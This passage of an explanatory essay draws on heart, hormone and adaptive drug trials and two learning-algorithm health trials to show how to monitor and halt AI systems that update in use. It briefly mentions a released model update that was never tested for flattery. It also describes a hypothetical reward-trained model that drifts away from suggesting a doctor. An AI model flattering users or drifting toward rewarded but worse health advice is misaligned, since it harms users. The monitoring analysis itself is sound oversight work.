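Moricizine stayed in the trial, but the researchers changed the preliminary period, in which every patient had taken an active drug to see whether it suppressed their extra heartbeats. They now gave half the patients a placebo for the first two weeks. By July 1991 there had been 15 sudden deaths on moricizine in those two weeks and 3 on placebo, and the board recommended stopping moricizine too. Under the earlier design, with no placebo group for comparison, nobody could have told how many of those deaths the drug had caused.

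### The Women's Health Initiative: several outcomes at once

The Women's Health Initiative tested whether estrogen plus progestin would prevent heart disease in 16,608 postmenopausal women. The hormones were already in wide use and might affect many diseases, some for the better and some for the worse. *Monitoring and reporting of the Women's Health Initiative randomized hormone therapy trials* (Anderson, Kooperberg and colleagues, 2007) describes how the monitoring board prepared for such mixed effects. Statisticians asked each member whether they would stop the trial given various hypothetical interim results, then used the answers to help write guidelines that matched the members' judgment.

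The plan used O'Brien-Fleming boundaries, with interim analyses every six months and overall false alarm rates of 5% for benefit and 10% for harm. It also included a global index, which counted the first serious event each woman had from a fixed list. The board would consider stopping for harm if the result for one disease crossed its boundary and the index also indicated harm, with a z-statistic below −1.0.

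The planners of the Women's Health Initiative expected the hormones to act slowly, so their statistical test gave little weight to early events, but the harm to the heart came early. In 1998, after another hormone trial had reported a rise in heart disease in the first year, the board asked to see unweighted results too. In 2000 and 2001 it had the investigators warn participants about heart attacks, strokes and blood clots, while the trial continued. Board members Wittes, Barrett-Connor and colleagues write in *Monitoring the randomized trials of the Women's Health Initiative* (2007) that they spent several years deliberating over what to recommend.

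The table shows the data up to February 28, 2002, after an average of five years of follow-up. The hazard ratio is the rate of an event on hormones divided by the rate on placebo.

| Outcome | Hormones (8,506 women) | Placebo (8,102 women) | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | 160 | 119 | 1.29 |
| Stroke | 120 | 80 | 1.41 |
| Blood clot in the lung | 66 | 31 | 1.99 |
| Invasive breast cancer | 160 | 116 | 1.28 |
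| Colorectal cancer | 41 | 63 | 0.61 |
| Hip fracture | 42 | 61 | 0.64 |
| Death from any cause | 214 | 203 | 0.98 |
| Any event in the global index | 713 | 592 | 1.14 |

The z-statistic for breast cancer had passed its limit of −2.32, reaching −3.19, and the global index was at −1.62. The statisticians repeated the analysis with data to the end of April, and both conditions still held. On May 31 the board unanimously recommended stopping, and the sponsor accepted. The overall excess of harm was about one woman in 100 over five years, which the board considered too much for a treatment meant to prevent disease in healthy women.

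Without the weighting, the z-statistic for breast cancer was −2.05, which did not cross the boundary. The first published report used the simpler unweighted analysis, and some critics then questioned whether the increase in breast cancer was real.

### ALTITUDE: stopped without crossing a boundary

ALTITUDE tested aliskiren, a blood pressure drug, in 8,561 people with type 2 diabetes who were at high risk of heart and kidney disease and were already taking a related drug. Parving, Brenner and colleagues (2012) report in *Cardiorenal End Points in a Trial of Aliskiren for Type 2 Diabetes* that the trial planned two interim analyses for benefit, using an O'Brien-Fleming type of spending function. The second took place on December 14, 2011, after 69% of the expected events had been recorded.

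Singapore's drug regulator, the HSA, published the figures in *Early termination of aliskiren study due to adverse events* (2012). The main outcome, which combined cardiovascular deaths with serious heart, stroke and kidney events, had occurred in 581 patients on aliskiren and 542 on placebo. The p-value was 0.17, and it would have had to be below about 0.02 to cross the stopping boundary at that point. But 2.6% of the aliskiren group had had a stroke, against 2.0% on placebo, and high potassium, low blood pressure and serious kidney problems were also more common with aliskiren.

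The charter for the ALTITUDE trial of aliskiren did not provide for a futility analysis, but the monitoring committee's statistician did one. Even assuming the effect the planners had hoped for, the conditional power (the chance that the completed trial would show a statistically significant benefit) was less than 1 in 10,000. The committee recommended stopping the drug because no likely benefit could offset the adverse events. NEJM's *ALTITUDE Study of Aliskiren Terminated Early by Novartis* (2011) carried Novartis's announcement six days later.

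In the final data, there were 147 strokes with aliskiren and 122 with placebo, a difference that could still have been due to chance (p = 0.11). The excess of high potassium was too large to plausibly be due to chance. The case for stopping didn't depend on proof that aliskiren caused strokes, because the committee needed much less evidence of harm once the hope of benefit was gone.

Later events in other aliskiren trials show how little power a board has. European regulators advised against the combination in diabetic patients, and regulators stopped aliskiren for these patients in ATMOSPHERE, a heart failure trial. The trial's committee objected. In *Challenges to Data Monitoring Committees When Regulatory Authorities Intervene* (2016), committee members Swedberg, Borer and colleagues argue that regulators should trust a board to keep patients safe. Novartis also ended a third trial, APOLLO,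 and the German drug bulletin arznei-telegramm reported that it did so against the monitoring board's advice.

### Why boards treat boundaries as guidelines

In October 1971 the Coronary Drug Project's committee considered whether to stop dextrothyroxine, another of the drugs it was testing. The death rate was higher than on placebo, but the z-statistic was only 1.88. The statisticians had earlier searched through 48 patient characteristics and found a higher-risk group in which the drug seemed to increase deaths and a lower-risk group in which it seemed to reduce them. Because a search that broad is almost certain to find such differences by chance, the committee had waited for new data. Over the next ten months the harm in the higher-risk group continued (5.4% died, against 3.8% on placebo), while the benefit in the lower-risk group disappeared (2.5% against 2.4%). The committee voted unanimously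 to stop the drug in the higher-risk group and by 7 votes to 6 to stop it in the lower-risk group.

In May 1970 the committee voted to stop high-dose estrogen for higher-risk men but, by 7 votes to 5, to continue it for lower-risk men. Lower-risk men on estrogen were dying slightly less often than those on placebo, but they were having more than twice as many nonfatal heart attacks (6.7% against 2.9%). The next day the Policy Board, whose five members were all independent of the project, overruled the committee and stopped the drug for everyone.

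In the Women's Health Initiative, a parallel trial gave estrogen alone to women who had had a hysterectomy. By November 2003, strokes were close to the stopping boundary, but no boundary had been crossed, and 623 women in each group had had an event in the global index. The board could not agree on a recommendation, so the sponsor convened a second committee. The sponsor then ended the trial in February 2004, citing the strokes and the lack of any benefit to the heart.

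Boards have also let trials continue when early results looked bad. *The agonising negative trend in monitoring of clinical trials* (DeMets, Pocock and Julian, 1999) describes ISIS-1, a trial of the drug atenolol in 16,000 heart attack patients. Early on, deaths on atenolol were higher by two standard errors, but the board let the trial continue, and the drug ultimately reduced deaths by 15%. In CARET, a trial of beta-carotene in smokers and asbestos workers, the board recommended stopping 21 months early, although the rise in lung cancer had not met the stopping criteria. A Finnish trial had just found the same rise, and a boundary calculated only from CARET's data could not take that into account.

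The hardest decision is whether to continue a trial once benefit is unlikely but harm is unproven. PROMISE tested milrinone, which helped people with heart failure to exercise. Doctors might have kept prescribing it for that benefit if the trial had shown only that it didn't prolong life, so the board waited until deaths crossed the boundary for harm. By then 168 of 561 patients on milrinone had died, compared with 127 of 527 on placebo. Waiting made the result clear enough to guide other doctors, but it exposed patients in the trial to more risk.

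These examples are a good argument against stopping trials automatically, but a weaker one for trusting any particular board. In a 7 to 6 vote, well-informed people looked at the same data and disagreed, and replacing one member could have reversed the decision. No one can find out what would have happened to the patients if the vote had gone the other way.

### Trials stopped early for benefit

Trials that stop early for benefit tend to overstate the benefit, just as early alarms tend to overstate harm. In *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects*, Bassler, Briel and colleagues (2010) compared 91 such trials with 424 that addressed the same questions but did not stop early. On average, the relative risk in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the others. If a drug cut deaths by 20% in the completed trials, a stopped trial would typically have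 shown a cut of about 43%. The gap was largest in trials with fewer than 500 events, and a formal stopping rule did not reduce it.

Several statisticians wrote to the journal to dispute what this implied. They objected to using the completed trials as the standard of truth, because those trials did not have a lucky start and so tend to underestimate the treatment's effect. They did not deny that stopped trials overestimate it. *Meta-analysis of clinical trials with early stopping* (Schou and Marschner, 2013) found that leaving stopped trials out of a pooled analysis makes treatments look worse than they are, while including them gives almost unbiased results.

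Suppose many identical trials test a drug that works. Each has about 90% power and one interim analysis halfway through, and stops then if its z-score crosses the O'Brien-Fleming boundary of 2.80. About 31% of the trials stop early, and they overestimate the effect by 50% on average. The other 69% run to the end and underestimate it by 11% on average. The average estimate from the stopped trials is therefore 1.7 times that from the completed trials. If an analyst pools all the trials and weights each by its size, these errors cancel.

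The inflated figure is cancelled out only if somebody carries out the other trials. DeMets, Pocock and Julian warn that after an early stop there may be none, which leaves nothing to offset it. Goodman argued a year before the Bassler study that boards must weigh each case on its merits, because an early result can help people sooner and researchers can continue follow-up by other means (quoted in I.M. Matters, *When trials are cut short, who benefits?*, 2009). Stopping may be the best decision for patients even when the published effect is too large. An AI operator who ends a test early because an update looks good can check the gain by keeping some users on the reference version.

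### What the boards could rely on

In all these trials the treatment stayed the same. A woman who joined the Women's Health Initiative late took the same hormones as one who joined at the start, so the board could combine five years of results. An assistant updated every night would have had about 1,900 versions in that time. It also made sense to wait for more data on clofibrate because the drug was not changing. When an early signal fades in a system that keeps learning, the signal may have been due to chance, or the system may have changed and may change back.

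The boards also had a concurrent control group, people who received the placebo over the same period. The Coronary Drug Project shows how badly other comparisons can mislead. Among men assigned to clofibrate, 15.0% of those who took at least 80% of their capsules died within five years, compared with 24.6% of those who took fewer. The placebo group, whose capsules contained lactose, had the same pattern, with 15.1% and 28.2%, so the difference was not good evidence for the drug. Men who reliably take their pills differ from men who don't, in ways that 40 recorded characteristics could not fully explain. Users who choose to switch on an AI system's newest version probably differ from other users too, so comparing the two groups would not show what the update does.

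Everyone in these trials had agreed beforehand on what counted as harm. Death needs little definition. In ALTITUDE, specialists who did not know which drug a patient had taken checked the reported heart and kidney events. The Women's Health Initiative chose the outcomes in its global index in advance so that nobody could pick them to suit the results. By comparison, OpenAI released the GPT-4o update without testing it for flattery, so a board would have had no test results on flattery to act on.

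Finally, the independent members could vote to stop a trial without losing anything themselves. DeMets, Pocock and Julian want board members to receive ordinary consulting fees and hold no investments in the sponsor, so that their income does not depend on the vote. By contrast, an engineer whose project would be suspended by a freeze has a stake in the decision, as does an executive who expects competitors' systems to keep learning in the meantime.

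## Disputed trials: changing treatment as results arrive

The heart, hormone and diabetes trials kept each patient's odds of getting each treatment fixed throughout. Other trials shift the odds towards whichever treatment is doing better, a method called response-adaptive randomization. These trials are a closer match for an AI system that learns in use, because results from earlier patients affect how later ones are treated. Statisticians have argued for four decades over whether the method protects patients and whether its results are convincing.

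### Thompson's rule and the urn

In 1933 William R. Thompson proposed giving each new patient a treatment with a probability equal to the current probability that it is the better one. Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, think this was the first adaptive trial design of any kind. If p_A and p_B are the success rates of treatments A and B, the rule is:

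chance of receiving A = P(p_A > p_B, given the results so far)

The calculation usually starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then revises that belief after each patient.

A simpler rule, play-the-winner, repeats a treatment after a success and switches after a failure. Doctors can then predict the next assignment and use it to choose whom to enroll. A randomized version avoids this with an urn that starts with one ball for each treatment. The researcher draws a ball to assign the patient's treatment, puts it back, and then adds a ball for the same treatment if it succeeds or for the other treatment if it fails.

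| Patient | Chance of A, Thompson | Chance of A, urn | Assigned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | A | Success |
| 2 | 67% | 67% | B | Failure |
| 3 | 83% | 75% | A | Failure |
| 4 | 70% | 60% | | |

Under Thompson's rule, a few results can greatly change the chance of assigning each treatment. A common fix, by Thall and Wathen, raises each treatment's probability of being better to a power below 1, then rescales these values to add up to 100%. With a power of one half, a 90% probability becomes a 75% chance of assignment.

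Thompson's rule works equally well for choosing advertisements or messages. In the health trials Oralytics and MiWaves, an algorithm of this kind chose when to prompt participants. Robertson and colleagues write that the method is hugely popular in machine learning but rare in medicine.

A language model trained on rewards does much the same thing without keeping a tally. Suppose it answers half of its health questions directly and suggests a doctor for the other half, and users reward the direct answers more often. Each update makes direct answers more likely, until the model seldom suggests a doctor and little new evidence arrives about whether that reply would have served people better.

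A language model that keeps learning while deployed is harder to monitor than an adaptive trial. The trial changes only patients' odds of getting each drug, while the drugs stay the same, but an update to the model's weights can also change its answers to unrelated questions.

### ECMO: three trials of one treatment

Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) pumps a newborn's blood through an artificial lung, which gives the baby's lungs time to recover. In the early 1980s Robert Bartlett's team at the University of Michigan believed ECMO saved lives and used the urn so that few infants would go without it. The first infant received ECMO and survived. The second received conventional treatment and died, which left three ECMO balls and one conventional ball in the urn. The other ten infants received ECMO and survived.

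| Trial | Deaths with ECMO | Deaths with conventional treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 1985 | 0 of 11 | 1 of 1 |
| Boston, 1989 | 1 of 29 | 4 of 10 |
| United Kingdom, 1996 | 30 of 93 | 54 of 92 |

The Michigan result persuaded few people because the whole comparison depended on one infant, who might have died on either treatment. Statisticians also disagreed about how surprising the result was. If ECMO made no difference, the second infant would have died and the other eleven would have lived on either treatment. The urn would still have given ECMO to all eleven survivors 5.1% of the time, close to the usual threshold for significance. But a statistician who counts only the sequences that put exactly one infant on conventional treatment, as the trial did, finds that this infant is the one who died 62% of the time.

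The second calculation discards useful evidence. The urn tends to produce such a lopsided split when an infant on conventional treatment dies early, so the split is evidence of how the treatments performed. Even so, a result that can move from 5% to 62% depending on a technical choice is a weak basis for changing medical practice.

The Boston trial assigned infants to conventional treatment or ECMO with equal odds until four in one group had died, then gave every later infant the other treatment. By then, 4 of 10 infants on conventional treatment had died and none of the 9 on ECMO. If the treatments were equally good, the chance of a split at least that favorable to ECMO was 5.4%, so doubts remained. The trial's statistician, James Ware, accepted that more patients on conventional treatment would have made the evidence stronger. According to *Does clinical equipoise apply to cluster randomized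 trials in health research?*, he chose an adaptive design because he thought it wrong to keep randomizing infants while the results strongly favored one treatment.

The British trial gave infants an equal chance of receiving either treatment throughout, and enrolled 185 before its monitoring committee advised stopping. It left little doubt that ECMO saved lives. But 92 of the infants received conventional treatment, and about 24 more of them died than would have at the ECMO group's death rate. The Michigan design had protected the infants in its own trial, but its weak evidence led to later trials in which more infants received the less effective treatment.

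Robertson and colleagues blame the ECMO controversy for the near absence of response-adaptive trials over the next 20 years. They also think critics generalize too far from it, since the urn is only one of many methods. A later trial of the antidepressant fluoxetine used the same urn but assigned a first batch of patients without adapting the odds, which prevented such an extreme split.

### Whether adaptation protects participants

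In 2011 Edward Korn and Boris Freidlin argued that response-adaptive randomization offers patients little in a trial of two treatments. In their simulations it needed more patients than equal randomization to reach the same statistical power. A larger trial can leave as many people doing badly as a smaller one, even if a larger share receives the better treatment.

In 2015, Thall, Fox and Wathen found that in some of their simulated trials with up to 200 patients, Thompson's rule had as much as a 43% chance of giving the worse treatment to at least 20 more patients than the better one. An early run of bad luck can make the better treatment look worse. The rule then assigns few patients to it, so the mistake takes a long time to correct.

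Robertson and colleagues, who set out to present the less familiar arguments for the method, repeated the test with more designs. When the true success rates were 25% and 35%, a lopsided split toward the worse treatment occurred in about 14% of 200-patient trials under Thompson's rule, 7% under coin tossing, and 1% or less under the urn. When the better treatment's success rate was 45%, such splits were much less common under Thompson's rule than under coin tossing. The danger is therefore greatest when the treatments are nearly equal, which is also when receiving the worse one harms a patient least.

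There is also less to gain in that situation. With success rates of 25% and 35%, equal odds produce an average of 60 successes in 200 patients, and even a perfect rule that gave everyone the better treatment would produce only 70. When the difference is very large, an ordinary trial with interim looks soon stops. So with two treatments, changing the odds helps much only within a fairly narrow range of differences.

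Donald Berry, who has designed many adaptive trials, replied to Korn and Freidlin that the method has more to offer when there are several treatments, because it can move patients away from the poor ones. *The Bayesian Design of Adaptive Clinical Trials* overstates the case when it credits Berry with disproving their conclusion, because simulations of trials with several treatments have also given mixed results. In the simulations that Robertson and colleagues review, variants of Thompson's rule were often less likely than equal odds to find the best treatment, while a design built to preserve power gained two to four percentage points with three treatments.

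The ethical dispute is partly about whom a trial should benefit. In 2015 Spencer Hey and Jonathan Kimmelman objected that a two-treatment adaptive trial generally needs more participants, and so exposes more people to the burdens of research. In *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials*, Berry finds it ironic that critics call the method unethical, because Thompson invented it to avoid sacrificing patients to the inferior treatment. Berry also cites an article by Meurer and colleagues on the many volunteers who wrongly believe that a trial's purpose is to improve their own health, a belief that would be slightly less wrong in an adaptive trial.

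Sim (2019), in *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, points out a difficulty for the defenders. If it is unethical to give people a treatment that the data suggest is worse, giving it to fewer people is only a partial remedy. The method reduces total harm, but a patient who receives that treatment under 80:20 odds is no better off than one who receives it under 50:50 odds.

### Harm rates and the split that reveals them

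Equal odds do not always give a trial the most power. For outcomes that either happen or don't, the best split depends on how variable each treatment's results are:

share on A = √(p_A(1 − p_A)) / [√(p_A(1 − p_A)) + √(p_B(1 − p_B))]

If two versions of the imaginary assistant have harm rates of 1% and 2%, this formula assigns 58% of the measured cases to the more harmful version, because its higher rate is harder to estimate precisely.

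Robertson and colleagues also discuss a formula that minimizes the number of failures for a fixed statistical power. It assigns A a share of √p_A / (√p_A + √p_B), where p is the success rate. For success rates of 99% and 98%, the more harmful version receives 49.9% of participants. When harm is rare, even a design meant to spare participants splits them almost equally. Adapting the odds can protect users once the operator knows which version is worse, but it does little to reduce harm while the operator is finding that out.

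### When users change during the test

Changing the odds also makes a test vulnerable to time trends, such as a gradual change in how ill new patients are. Tests of AI systems have the same problem when the systems' users change. Suppose an operator moves traffic to a new version over two weeks. In the second week, people ask easier questions, which halves the harm rate of both versions.

| Period | Share of traffic on new version | Harm rate, reference version | Harm rate, new version |
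|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 10% | 2% | 3% |
| Week 2 | 90% | 1% | 1.5% |
| Both weeks pooled | 50% | 1.9% | 1.65% |

The new version causes 50% more harm in each week but looks safer overall, because most of its traffic came in the easier week. This is Simpson's paradox. If the traffic split had stayed constant, both versions would have had the same mix of easy and hard weeks.

Robertson and colleagues report simulations of 100-patient trials in which two treatments were equally good but the success rate of both rose by up to 24 percentage points. Thall and Wathen's version of Thompson's rule had a false alarm rate of about 9% without a trend and almost 15% with the steepest one. For a rule that gave patient benefit more weight, the rate rose from 5% to almost 25%. The rate for the design that minimizes failures at fixed power stayed just above 5% throughout. Designs that guaranteed the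 control group a steady share of patients were especially robust.

Researchers concluded from those simulations that a trend does serious damage only if it changes the chance of success by more than about 25%. But the assistant's operator is looking for an increase in harm of one percentage point, and a drift of one point is enough to hide that.

Comparing the versions within each week, then combining the weekly differences, removes the problem in the table. Korn and Freidlin found that such an analysis eliminated the extra false alarms in trials but also increased the number of patients needed and the chance of receiving the worse treatment. If almost everyone is on one version in a given week, that week's comparison contains little information.

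### Aducanumab: a halt that the company reversed

Researchers can change a trial's treatment while keeping the odds of assignment to each group fixed. Aducanumab is an antibody that removes amyloid, a protein that accumulates in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In 2015 the drug company Biogen began two trials of it with the same design, EMERGE and ENGAGE, each with about 1,640 participants. Both compared a low dose, a high dose and a placebo over 18 months.

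About two-thirds of the participants carried ApoE4, a gene variant that makes brain swelling from the drug more likely. At first, the "high dose" was 6 milligrams per kilogram of body weight for carriers and 10 for non-carriers. An amendment later allowed people who had paused treatment because of swelling to return to their full dose, and in March 2017 Biogen raised the carriers' high dose to 10 as well. People who joined late could therefore receive much more of the drug than people who joined early, although they all counted as one group.

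In March 2019 Biogen stopped both trials for futility. The analysis used data up to December 2018, when about half of the participants had had time to finish. Conditional power was below the planned limit of 20%. The calculation pooled the two trials to predict the remaining results, so it assumed that the drug worked equally well in both.

More data had arrived by the time of the announcement, and the two trials' results differed. In EMERGE, people on the high dose declined 22% more slowly than those on placebo (p = 0.01). In ENGAGE, they declined 2% faster (p = 0.83). Biogen said in October 2019 that it would seek approval after all. It argued that ENGAGE had enrolled people sooner, so fewer of them had received the full high dose. Among people who joined after the dose increase, the decline was 30% slower in EMERGE and 27% slower in ENGAGE.

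The explanation is plausible, because a larger dose of an effective drug should do more. But Biogen chose that subgroup after seeing the results, and it was much smaller than the whole trial. In November 2020, 10 of the 11 advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) voted against treating EMERGE as the main evidence that the drug worked, and the other was uncertain. The FDA still granted accelerated approval in June 2021 because the drug removes amyloid. Biogen gave up the drug in 2024 without finishing a trial that could settle the question.

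An AI operator would face this dispute after almost every halt. When a month's data show too much harm, the engineers can reply that a recent update fixed the problem, and they can usually find a stretch of good days to support the claim. Even if the assistant's harm rate stayed at 2% all month, there would be a 24% chance of finding two harms or fewer in the 200 cases graded over the last two days, a rate no higher than the accepted 1%. The operator can prevent much of the argument by recording in advance which versions an alarm applies to. If the engineers claim that the latest version fixed the problem, the operator can freeze that version and test it on new cases.

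### What the international draft guideline requires

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together drug regulators and industry, endorsed a draft guideline on adaptive trials on June 25, 2025. FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) is the American edition of that draft. It applies to confirmatory trials, the late-stage trials that support a drug's approval. It covers only changes that the researchers planned before the trial began, and excludes changes based entirely on information from outside the trial, so it does not resolve a dispute like the one over aducanumab.

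Companies would have to make few adaptations and justify each one. They would have to specify the timing of interim analyses, the expected rule for each change and the statistical method. They would also have to control the rate of false positives and show that the estimated effect is reliable. An independent committee should see the unblinded results, but the company generally should not. Simulations that are critical to justifying a design must include a well-understood design for comparison, such as one that never adapts. The draft also recommends futility rules that a committee can override.

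The draft treats time trends as the main problem with response-adaptive randomization. It discourages outright the predictable form of play-the-winner. A company that wants to change the odds of assignment must fix the procedure in advance and explain how it will deal with changes in patients or background care. One accepted approach is to change the odds only once or a few times, analyze each stage separately, and combine the results with weights chosen beforehand.

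This approach suits nightly updates. Let z_k be how much more harm the newest version causes than the reference version on night k, measured in standard errors. With equal weights, the combined statistic after ten nights is (z_1 + … + z_10)/√10. Earlier results shape each night's version, but if no version is more harmful than the reference, they cannot raise the expected value of z_k above zero. If z_k averages 0.6 over the ten nights, the combined statistic is 1.9, above the one-sided 5% threshold of 1.64. With very few harms a night, z_k is unreliable, so an operator would need longer stages or an e-process.

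The guideline, E20, appears to still be a draft. FDA published it for comment in September 2025, marked "Not for implementation". In comments collected by EMA, the European medicines regulator, respondents ask for more examples and explicit coverage of platform trials, which add and drop treatments as they go. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, quotes one respondent who objects that many of the considerations apply equally to trials that don't adapt. Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* (2026) lists only one final guideline from the June 2026 assembly, an annex on good clinical practice. GMP Publishing's *ICH* news page lists E20 among the drafts in public consultation in November 2025, and lists only a guideline on drug stability as adopted at the November 2026 assembly.

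### The case for a holdout, and its cost

A randomly chosen holdout serves the same purpose for an AI system as a protected control group in an adaptive trial. It helps to separate the effect of an update from changes in the users or their questions. It also keeps a working earlier version in service, which makes a rollback less risky.

To detect a doubling of harm from 1% to 2% with 90% power and a 5% false alarm rate, a holdout comparison needs about 2,500 graded cases from each group. At 100 cases a day across both groups, grading takes 50 days, compared with 12 days for a single test against the fixed 1% standard. The operator of the imaginary assistant should therefore rely on the fixed standard for the first alarm, then grade extra cases from both groups and use the holdout to find the cause.

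The holdout can be small because reviewers see only 100 of the assistant's 1,000,000 daily interactions, and they can take 50 of those from a holdout that receives 1% of the traffic. In a clinical trial, by contrast, every patient supplies an outcome, so a small control group provides little information.

Suppose the new version has halved the harm rate from 2% to 1%. A holdout of 1% of users on the old version then causes 100 additional harms a day, whereas splitting users equally would cause 5,000 and give the reviewers no more information. The small holdout loses this advantage for harms found only through complaints or incident reports, because the number of reports depends on how many people use each version.

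People in the holdout still have a fair complaint if the operator believes their version is worse, but its strength depends on the operator's grounds for that belief. Doctors were confident in the heart drugs that CAST showed to be deadly, and an engineer's confidence in an untested update deserves no more weight. Until good evidence arrives, nobody knows which group is better off. Once it does, Sim's objection applies in full, however small the holdout is.

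Consent is another problem. In Boston, the researchers sought consent only from parents whose infants had been assigned ECMO, and parents of infants on conventional treatment did not know their infants were in a trial. Software companies often run A/B tests without telling the people in them, which is easier to defend when the test changes the color of a button than when it changes medical advice.

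An operator can move people in and out of the holdout so that nobody stays on an old version for long. But a harm that builds up over months, such as dependence on a chatbot, will show up only if the same people stay in each group. Fixes for known security holes should go to both groups, even though this changes the reference version slightly. The operator should also decide in advance how much evidence of lower harm will end the holdout. Once that evidence arrives, everyone moves to the better version, and a frozen copy of it becomes the reference for later updates.

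## Health trials in which a learning algorithm chose the treatment

In two recent health trials, an algorithm made every treatment decision and kept updating itself from participants' responses. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes how the research teams monitored these algorithms and what went wrong.

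The first trial, Oralytics, was meant to improve tooth-brushing, and the second, MiWaves, was meant to reduce cannabis use. Twice a day, the algorithm either sent an encouraging message (a prompt) to a participant's phone or sent nothing.

| | Oralytics | MiWaves |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 79 dental patients in Los Angeles | 122 cannabis users aged 18 to 25 across the US |
| Dates | September 2023 to July 2024 | March to May 2024 |
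| Time in the trial | 70 days | 30 days |
| Decisions per participant | 140 | 60 |
| Updates | Weekly | Daily |
| Reward | Brushing quality in seconds, minus a penalty for too many prompts | Use of the app, scored from 0 to 3 |

Both algorithms used a form of Thompson sampling, which favors an option more as the evidence for it grows. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the Oralytics version. Every Sunday, the algorithm fitted one model to everyone's data so far. The model predicted how much a prompt would help, given the time of day, the person's recent brushing, the number of recent prompts and whether the person had opened the app the day before. The algorithm converted this prediction into a probability of sending a prompt, then made a random draw to decide whether to send one. Other software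 picked the message at random, so learning affected only whether a prompt was sent.

In simulations based on the trial's data, sharing one model among all participants raised average brushing quality only slightly, from 69.4 seconds with a separate model for each person to 69.7 seconds.

The MiWaves model combined group data with adjustments for each person. *MiWaves Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Ghosh, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a reward of 0 points when a participant ignored the app and 3 when a participant completed a check-in and reported thinking about or using the app's suggestions. The reward did not include cannabis use, because the team assumed that people who engaged more with the app would use less cannabis.

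### Severity levels and planned fallbacks

Both teams sorted possible faults into three classes before their trials began. A red fault damages participants' experience or the usefulness of the data, for example when someone receives far too many prompts, and needs immediate repair. A yellow fault prevents the algorithm from learning or from using its latest decision rule. It is less urgent because a fallback procedure chosen in advance can take over. A green fault is anything researchers must document so they can allow for it when they analyze the data.

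The main fallback in Oralytics was a stored schedule. Each morning the algorithm planned every remaining prompt of a participant's 70 days, and the phone saved the plan when the participant opened the app. If no newer plan arrived, the app followed the saved one. For its first two weeks, a plan relied on the participant's latest brushing record. After that, it gave each prompt a 50% chance of being sent. The algorithm also used a 50% chance whenever it failed to build a schedule. The system recorded missing or malformed data but left them out of the next update.

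MiWaves had no stored schedule. If the algorithm failed to make a decision, the program that coordinated the system sent a prompt with 50% probability. If an update failed, the algorithm kept using its last working decision rule, in effect a short freeze. Neither trial's fallbacks included a rollback, so they could not undo an update that ran correctly but gave the algorithm a harmful decision rule.

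Tossing a coin was a reasonable fallback because either option was acceptable for any participant. It would be a poor fallback for a system that chooses between drug doses or answers medical questions, where a tested, fixed version would be safer.

Fallbacks also protected the trials' scientific value. The US National Institutes of Health, which funded Oralytics, requires researchers to register a trial's design in advance. If engineers had improvised changes to the algorithm after each crash, other scientists could not have known exactly what treatment participants received.

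### Crashes, blank schedules and a mix-up

The Oralytics team had less than two months to build its monitoring system. The team used broad automatic checks that sent emails when something failed, and staff reviewed a dashboard every day. The table adds up the faults that Trella and colleagues list by date, measured in participant-days (one participant affected for one day).

| Fault in Oralytics | Days | Participant-days affected | Fallback |
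|---|---|---|---|
| The algorithm's server was down | 4 | 94 | Stored schedule |
| The algorithm could not read its database | 3 | 7 | 50% chance of each prompt |
| App data were missing or malformed | 8 | 8 | Data left out of learning |

The total is 109 of 5,530 participant-days, or 2%. The stored schedule covered most of them. Some data went missing because, as more people joined the trial, the algorithm made more requests for data than the coordinating program would accept. The engineers restarted the database after each failure but had not found the cause when they reported the results.

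The automatic checks missed another fault. Early in the trial, staff noticed on the dashboard that very few participants had any prompts scheduled. The algorithm was working, but the coordinating program had not waited long enough for its output and had sent blank schedules to some phones. Engineers fixed this on the next business day. A blank schedule is a more awkward failure than a crash because it looks like a valid instruction to do nothing.

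MiWaves failed in a different way on its first day. Staff removed several fraudulent participants, but the system did not pass the removals to the algorithm. The algorithm's list of participants no longer matched the real one, and one participant received the decision meant for another. The engineers corrected the lists within a day. The worst result in this trial was an unwanted or missing message, but the same mistake in a system that sets insulin doses could kill someone, so such a system would have to check each person's identity before acting.

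The MiWaves computer also ran low on memory twice, which crashed the algorithm, its database and the coordinating program. The team, which had not planned for this fault, added memory and a new red warning, which went off once before the trial ended. One crash interrupted a daily update, so the algorithm used the previous rule until an update succeeded the next day.

A third problem arose when participants traveled to another time zone and missed a check-in, which could leave the algorithm with no data. This affected fewer than 3% of decisions, so the team excluded those decisions from learning and postponed the repair until after the trial. That was sensible for a small pilot, but in a larger system, repeatedly excluding such decisions would make the algorithm less able to learn what works for travelers.

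### Permitted ranges

The monitors never detected a probability or a number of prompts outside its permitted range in either trial. This is weak evidence about the safety of the learning. Both algorithms calculated the chance of a prompt by averaging the following function over the plausible values of x, the predicted benefit of sending one:

ρ(x) = 0.2 + 0.6 / (1 + c × e^(−bx))^k

Here b, c and k are positive constants fixed in advance. The second term is always between 0 and 0.6, so the chance of a prompt stays between 20% and 80% whatever the algorithm learns. Only a software or numerical error could break this limit, so checking it would not detect an algorithm that had learned to send prompts at the wrong times.

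Oralytics staff looked for participants who had received a prompt at every decision point in the past seven days, or at none. MiWaves used a stricter, automatic check, which flagged anyone who received 12 or more prompts, or 2 or fewer, at the week's 14 decision points. If every decision had been a coin toss, this check would have flagged about six of the trial's 488 full participant-weeks by chance.

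Surprisingly, then, the MiWaves check never went off. The algorithm may have favored one time of day strongly enough to even out the weekly totals, or the check may have missed some cases. Engineers can rule out the second explanation in advance by feeding a monitor bad data and confirming that it raises an alert.

### Algorithm fidelity

The severity classes come from an earlier paper on Oralytics, *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024). It defines algorithm fidelity as a learning algorithm's responsibility to protect participants and to keep the trial's data useful for later analysis. Protecting participants includes not sending so many prompts that they give up or so few that they don't benefit, and not draining their phones' batteries or storage.

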